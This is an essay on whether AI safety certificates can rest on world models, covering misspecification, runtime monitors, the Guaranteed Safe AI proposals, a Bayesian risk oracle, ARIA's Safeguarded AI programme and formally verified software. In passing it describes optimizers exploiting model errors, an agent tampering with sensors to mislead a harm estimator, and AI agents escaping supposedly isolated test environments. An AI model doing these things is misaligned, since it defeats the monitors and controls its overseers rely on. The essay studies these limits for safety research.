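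The error floor can fall even if the family never contains the truth. Suppose the engineers approximate the tray robot's payoff with k straight pieces of equal width instead of one line. The best such approximation is wrong by at most 0.125/k², so the chosen speed loses at most 0.25/k². Five pieces bring the loss down to 0.01 or less. The engineers can therefore stop patching if they can tolerate a small loss, but no number of pieces will match the true payoff exactly. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of inputs. If the payoff depended on ten settings instead of one, dividing each range into five would give almost 10 million pieces.

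Each enlargement also reopens the search for exploits, because a new parameter starts with little data and the optimizer may find errors that the smaller family didn't have. The procedure depends on seeing the misfit, and a monopolist who always charged the low price would never see it.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

Proponents of certifying AI systems against world models point out that a guarantee doesn't require an entirely accurate model, and cite cryptography and the formal verification of aircraft controllers. They suggest monitoring the environment while the AI system operates and, if the model turns out to be wrong, switching to a safe mode in which people can disable the system. The truth can then lie outside the family, as long as the monitor detects the error in time and the safe mode is really safe.

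Suppose the certificate for the warehouse robot assumes a fall rate of at most 0.05. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. It doubles the score after each fall, multiplies it by 0.947 after each running step without one, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 100. If the assumption is true, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the robot runs.

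If the real fall rate is 0.10, the alarm typically comes after about 220 running steps and 22 falls. Even if the robot falls at every step, the alarm comes only after seven falls. That delay is acceptable if each fall sets the work back a few minutes, but the monitor can't help if one fall destroys the robot.

A useful monitor therefore has to measure something that changes before damage occurs. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its certificate assumes that the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it starts braking 1 metre from the wall. If an oily floor makes the brakes only half as effective, the monitor detects this as soon as the robot brakes. But the robot now needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

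If the robot taps its brakes for a tenth of a second on oil, well before it needs to stop, its speed drops by 0.1 metres per second instead of the expected 0.2. The monitor can then limit the robot to 1.4 metres per second, at which it can stop within a metre even on oil. But the tap tests only the floor under the robot at that moment, and the oil may begin just before the wall.

The monitor also checks only the assumptions someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a cipher is secure may assume that a certain calculation is too hard for an attacker, but it doesn't cover an attacker who recovers the key from the device's power consumption. Likewise, an optimizer searching for high scores in the model can find plans that go wrong without affecting any quantity the monitor measures.

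The safe mode needs its own guarantee that holds when the main model is wrong. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight has to switch to another controller, which depends on its own assumptions about the air and the aircraft.

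## Which case describes a safety world model of the open world?

Engineers who certify a warehouse robot can fence off its floor, but some researchers also want to certify AI systems that deal with customers, write software or plan experiments, whose environments have no such boundary. The result that patching ends when the problem is realizable helps these researchers only if a usable model family contains a true model of the part of the open world that the certificate depends on.

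### What a certificate would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or probability bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of what could happen.

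The model can leave out anything the specification doesn't depend on. If the specification requires only that the robot never hits a person, the model needs the positions of people but not the contents of the boxes. Some specifications need no world model. For example, engineers can prove from the robot's program alone that it never commands a speed above 2 metres per second. Proving that nobody gets hurt does take a world model, because that depends on what happens in the warehouse after the command.

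Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if engineers managed to build them.

| Level | What the engineers rely on |
|---|---|
| 0 | No world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which engineers test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by people |
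| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No world model, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows everything the detailed system can do. On the half-wet floor, a range of fall rates from 0 to 0.02 is sound, but the single rate 0.01 is not. So a level 4 model is a set-valued model with a proof that the set contains the truth. The video models that robot teams patched in 2026 are at level 1.

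One system can combine several levels, for example a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, but to need machine learning to model human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They acknowledge that many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that exact Bayesian learning, which would solve this in theory, usually takes too much computation.

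It also doubts that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. It proposes giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them.

### Does a limit on the probability suffice?

Proponents concede that nobody can know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will cause a catastrophe. They argue that an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is enough, and that a computer can find a valid limit in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states. If the limit is too loose, the developers keep the system contained, which is safe but a commercial failure.

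Such a limit is valid only for the model, so the engineers still need to estimate how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that includes this error rate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A robot that takes one step per second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so a 99% guarantee for the year requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. To support that figure by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 9.4 billion steps without an error, which would take one robot 300 years. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because many model errors would not lead to harm.

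It is also optimistic because ε has to describe the steps that the chosen policy takes. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is safe and passes verification, and that one in 10,000 is unsafe but passes because of an error in the model. An optimizer that picks at random from the plans that passed returns an unsafe one 1 time in 11. If the unsafe plans also score higher on the robot's task, an optimizer that favors high scores returns them more often.

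The specification can reduce this pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so a search for a safe plan can stop once it finds one. The pressure returns if the system also maximizes profit or speed among the certified plans.

They have two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans reliably, and if such a system is possible, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. This shows that someone or something could predict the results of particular plans, but a certificate needs more than that. A robot can reach the exit with a model of one aisle, while engineers need a model of every aisle to show that it damages nothing on any route. The system could also correct its plan along the way, whereas the certificate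 has to hold in advance.

Their other reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is right, but some strategies need more beliefs than others. A robot bolted to the floor is safe for people outside its reach if the bolts hold, while a robot that moves freely among people is safe only if many assumptions hold.

### A cautious oracle

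Another proposal, from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), is to keep many world models and rely on a pessimistic one. The paper compares the models to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The highest risk that any member predicts is then at least as high as the true risk, and a guardrail can reject any action for which that prediction exceeds a threshold.

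The oracle weights each theory by its Bayesian posterior probability. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as there really is. The theorem shows that some amount of data is enough, but not when engineers have collected that much.

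The paper has a different rule for data that depend on earlier actions, as patching data do. The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the most pessimistic theory on the list gives an upper limit on the risk of every action.

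All these bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that without it, the posterior for independent data settles on the theories closest to the truth, as Berk found. Bounding the risk under those theories does not guarantee a bound on the real risk.

On the half-wet floor, suppose the committee holds the earlier list of 1,001 single fall rates, equally weighted, and α is just under one in 100,000, which corresponds to 99% confidence. After 100,000 running steps on an even mix of tiles, typically only the rates 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 remain on the list. The oracle therefore puts the risk of a running step on a wet tile at 0.011 or less. The real risk is 0.02, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.015 would approve the step.

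Making the family larger can make the guardrail too cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α has to be below 10⁻³². The list then includes very improbable theories, some of which predict disaster from actions nobody has tried. Suppose one theory matches the true theory except that it predicts a fire if an unused switch is pressed. No observation lowers its probability relative to the true theory until somebody presses the switch, and the guardrail doesn't allow that. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

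The paper's experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chooses among ten slot machines whose average payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and a payoff above a certain threshold blows up the machine. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejects an action and explosions are frequent. With α close to 0, it rejects almost every action, so there are few explosions but the agent earns little reward. The oracle's family included all 1,024 possible strings, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true string is missing from it.

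Even if the family of theories includes the true one, the data may favour a wrong theory about harm. For example, the harm variable may record whether harm occurred in one theory and whether the sensors reported harm in another. The two theories agree as long as the sensors work. If an agent tampers with the sensors, the recorded data fit the second theory better, so its probability rises and that of the correct theory falls. The oracle can still block the first act of tampering if the correct theory is on the list and counts tampering as harmful.

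The paper lists two more open problems relevant to patching. The first is to base bounds on partial explanations, in the hope of removing the need for one theory that models everything correctly. The second is to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the neural network that estimates the risk.

### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of the idea is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple designed the programme in early 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

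In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that new models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and he now expected the necessary abilities to arrive without the agency's help. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, says the £18 million set aside for the cancelled training went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

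Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems, though existing projects continue, and moved the focus of applications to cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA opened another funding round with a deadline of 31 October. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

None of these reasons concerns misspecification, but the change moves the work towards software, where people wrote the rules and can often state them exactly. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Ammann keeps the wider ambition and lists energy grids, clinical trials, epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible later fields. She says the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness for scientific models of this kind. A consistent model can be wrong about the world, so consistency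 would be a much weaker basis for a safety certificate.

The thesis also calls for models that allow imprecise probabilities, and for monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs. It predicts that trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as computers take over the proofs.

### An agent inside the world it models

There is a general argument that any agent's model of the open world has to be misspecified. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the agent. The same holds for engineers and their computers, which are also part of the world they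 model.

Critics reply that a part need not be simpler than the whole. A program can print its own complete source code, and it can contain a description of a world that contains an equivalent program. The length of a description depends on how it is written, so being part of the world it describes doesn't by itself prevent a model from being exact.

The reply is correct about descriptions. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, an agent built out of cells could store the rules and a simple starting pattern. But it would still have to work out what follows from them. One cell's state 100 steps ahead can depend on 40,401 cells (201 × 201), and its state 1,000 steps ahead can depend on about 4 million. An agent made of cells can't in general simulate the whole grid as fast as the grid runs.

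MIRI's essay also concedes that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. The true dynamics would then be in its model family, but the model it plans with would contain errors. Those errors are what matter for patching, because the optimizer exploits the computed predictions.

The big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024) is that in many problems the world is much larger than the agent, so the agent does best by continually adapting. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) makes this more precise by describing an agent with limited capacity. The world appears complex and changing to this agent, so it has to discard old information to take in new.

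Whether the world seems to keep changing depends on what the agent can store. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet and dry on alternate days, and the robot can remember only one fall rate. It does best by updating that rate every day, so its patching never ends. A robot that could store two rates and whether the floor is wet today could eventually stop patching.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's place inside the world instead of imposing it. They treat the agent as a finite automaton simulated by a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. They prove that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, so it can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, a deterministic agent with ten bits of memory and an unchanging input must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps.

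They also prove that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, but only for agents whose goal is what they call interactivity. Interactivity measures how much the agent's past helps to predict its complex future behaviour, and in practice how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors. An agent that stops learning scores zero almost by definition. A robot that has to carry boxes has a different goal and may reach the best policy and stop learning. The theorems therefore show that no agent can model everything, but not that a certificate for a particular task needs a model beyond the engineers' capacity.

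### People who respond and things that are new

People change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a relationship estimated under one government policy may fail under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument against economic forecasting in 1976. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of self-driving cars, since human drivers may drive more aggressively around the cars once they are used to them.

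Suppose people step in front of the warehouse robot on 1% of its trips, and its brakes fail in one such encounter out of 1,000. The engineers certify at most two collisions per 100,000 trips, and the real rate is one. After some months, the workers have learned that the robot stops for them, and they step out on 10% of trips, which raises the rate to ten. The original model was accurate when the engineers tested it, but it became inaccurate because the robot's success changed how the workers behaved.

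If the family includes models in which people grow bolder with experience, the problem may be realizable again. The engineers could also allow for any behaviour, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. As long as the brakes fail no more often than before, there are then at most 100 collisions per 100,000 trips, even if people step out on every trip. That limit is fifty times too high for the certificate.

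Other agents can make an accurate forecast impossible. MIRI's essay gives the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders read the map and then build the road somewhere else. In the warehouse, if workers read the model's forecast of which aisle will be crowded and take the other one, the forecast is always wrong. A forecast of even odds is right if the workers then choose at random. Game theorists use equilibria of this kind. A construction called reflective oracles lets agents learn about each other without contradiction, but it requires unlimited computing power.

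New technology causes a different kind of error, because it adds states that the family doesn't include. A model of a warehouse with robots and people has no states with a drone in them, and data from before the drone arrived can't add them. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such shifts will happen, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. An optimizer might create one directly, for instance if the robot discovers it can ride on a forklift.

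The number of patches then depends on the pace of invention as well as on the number of wrong models at the start. If something new arrives once a year and the engineers need a month to notice and model it, the model is out of date for one month in twelve. Patching continues even if each patch works perfectly.

### Known physics and very large families

The best argument for realizability is that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current theories completely accurate in certain domains and propose that a certificate should also require the system to stay within those domains. If they are right, an optimizer would have no errors in the laws to exploit there.

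But a prediction also needs the present state. The paper acknowledges that even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws. Engineers would have to infer those facts from data, and the inference can be misspecified. Storing even one bit for each molecule in a gram of water would take about 4 billion terabytes. In a chaotic system where small errors double every second, extending a forecast by ten seconds requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate.

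Engineers can avoid tracking molecules by using a sound abstraction, which gives ranges guaranteed to contain the system's real behavior. The laws of physics narrow these ranges by ruling out some possibilities, such as a robot that gains energy from nowhere. The remaining ranges can still be too wide to certify that the system is safe.

A second argument replaces physics with the family of all computer programs. The Solomonoff prior gives every program some weight, with less for longer programs. If the world is computable, the true program is in this family and has positive weight, so the prior has a grain of truth. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 99% confidence, the earlier limit on surprises allows at most about 5.7 million bad rounds if the true program is 1,000 bits long, and about 5.6 billion if it is a million bits long.

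No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and any computable replacement leaves out some computable world. For any computable forecaster that predicts a sequence of bits, another program can run the forecaster and always output the bit to which the forecaster gives the lower probability. That sequence is computable, yet the forecaster favours the wrong bit every time. An adversary with a copy of the model and enough computing power could do the same.

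MIRI's essay adds that the prior predicts almost as well as any program in the family even when the world isn't computable. But good prediction doesn't ensure good actions. Without realizability, beliefs may never settle, and estimates of hidden causes may be bad. The known optimality results for AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with this prior, assume the family includes the true world.

A more practical version of the argument uses neural networks, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The error floor can therefore be made small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the network that achieves it or that this network will be practical to build. The theorem also covers only functions of the inputs the network receives, so a larger network doesn't help if nobody records which tiles are wet. A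 very flexible family of networks also brings back the problem with the single artificial neuron, where each test ruled out almost nothing.

Accuracy on recorded data also may not establish safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To certify a car, engineers need to know how worsening visibility affects its safety, which they may not be able to infer from a correlation. Zou also observes that learned world models often leave operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty outside the model.

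### Proofs about software

Formally verified software is a good test of how far a certificate's guarantees extend, because the verified part follows exact rules. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results to clients.

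The bugs came from violations of many different assumptions that the verified components relied on. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists some sources of these assumptions. The systems depended on an unverified operating system, for example to send network packets. They also depended on the verification tools and on specifications that could be too strong or too weak.

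The proofs narrowed down where the remaining errors could be, so the sixteen bugs in three systems don't show that verification is useless. They don't give a failure rate either. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. She adds that proof effort has historically grown steeply with system size.

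A world model's errors concentrate at the boundary between the part it models exactly and the surroundings. An optimizer that can't break the proof has a reason to search for errors there. In 2026, for example, AI agents left test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

### From a board game to a society

Nobody has measured how far different parts of the world are from realizable, but the arguments suggest an order.

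| Domain | Does a usable family contain the truth? | Main source of remaining errors | What patching can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Yes, exactly | The program's judgement of positions | The rules need no patches |
| Engineered device | Nearly, as ranges within its operating limits | Faults and conditions outside the limits | Errors below a stated tolerance |
| Robot in a room | Only as ranges, for limited tasks | Unrecorded conditions and people | Agreement on the tasks tested |
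| Biological laboratory | For the equipment, nearly; for organisms, rarely | Unknown facts about cells | Reliable equipment, slow progress on organisms |
| Society | Only as very wide ranges | People's responses and new technology | Temporary corrections |

The rules of a board game are exact, so patching only has to correct the program's evaluation of positions, as with KataGo. A certificate about the game does not cover the computer the game runs on.

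Engineered devices come close to realizability because engineers choose the materials and can enforce the operating limits. They can also test many identical copies, and running 10,000 pumps for a day gives as many hours of data as running one pump for 27 years. Engineers have made bridges much safer without a complete model of any bridge. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

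A robot in a room obeys known physics, but its engineers don't know the state of every tile or the intentions of every person. They can compensate by restricting the robot. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 0.025 joules at 0.1 metres per second. A proof that the arm never exceeds the lower speed limits how hard it can hit anyone in the room, but not the damage it can do if it is holding a knife. As the robot takes on more tasks, the engineers need more assumptions like the one that the arm holds nothing sharp.

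In a biological laboratory, engineers can model a sealed cabinet and its air filters much like any other device, but predicting whether a new molecule harms people is harder. The harm depends on cells that nobody can describe completely, and the experiments that would reveal an error may be slow, expensive or unethical. Researchers need about 30,000 people without a single case to show with 95% confidence that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. A certificate that the molecule stays inside the cabinet is therefore much more plausible than a certificate that it is harmless outside.

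For a society, the exact case cannot be achieved, and ranges widen quickly. If the number of people who use a service changes by between −5% and +10% a month, after three years it could be 0.16 to 31 times its present size. Engineers may still certify narrow claims over short periods, such as a limit on how much an AI system can spend in a day. For claims about how a society will respond to a powerful AI system over years, the misspecified case is the better description, and the system's influence on the society keeps adding to the model's errors.
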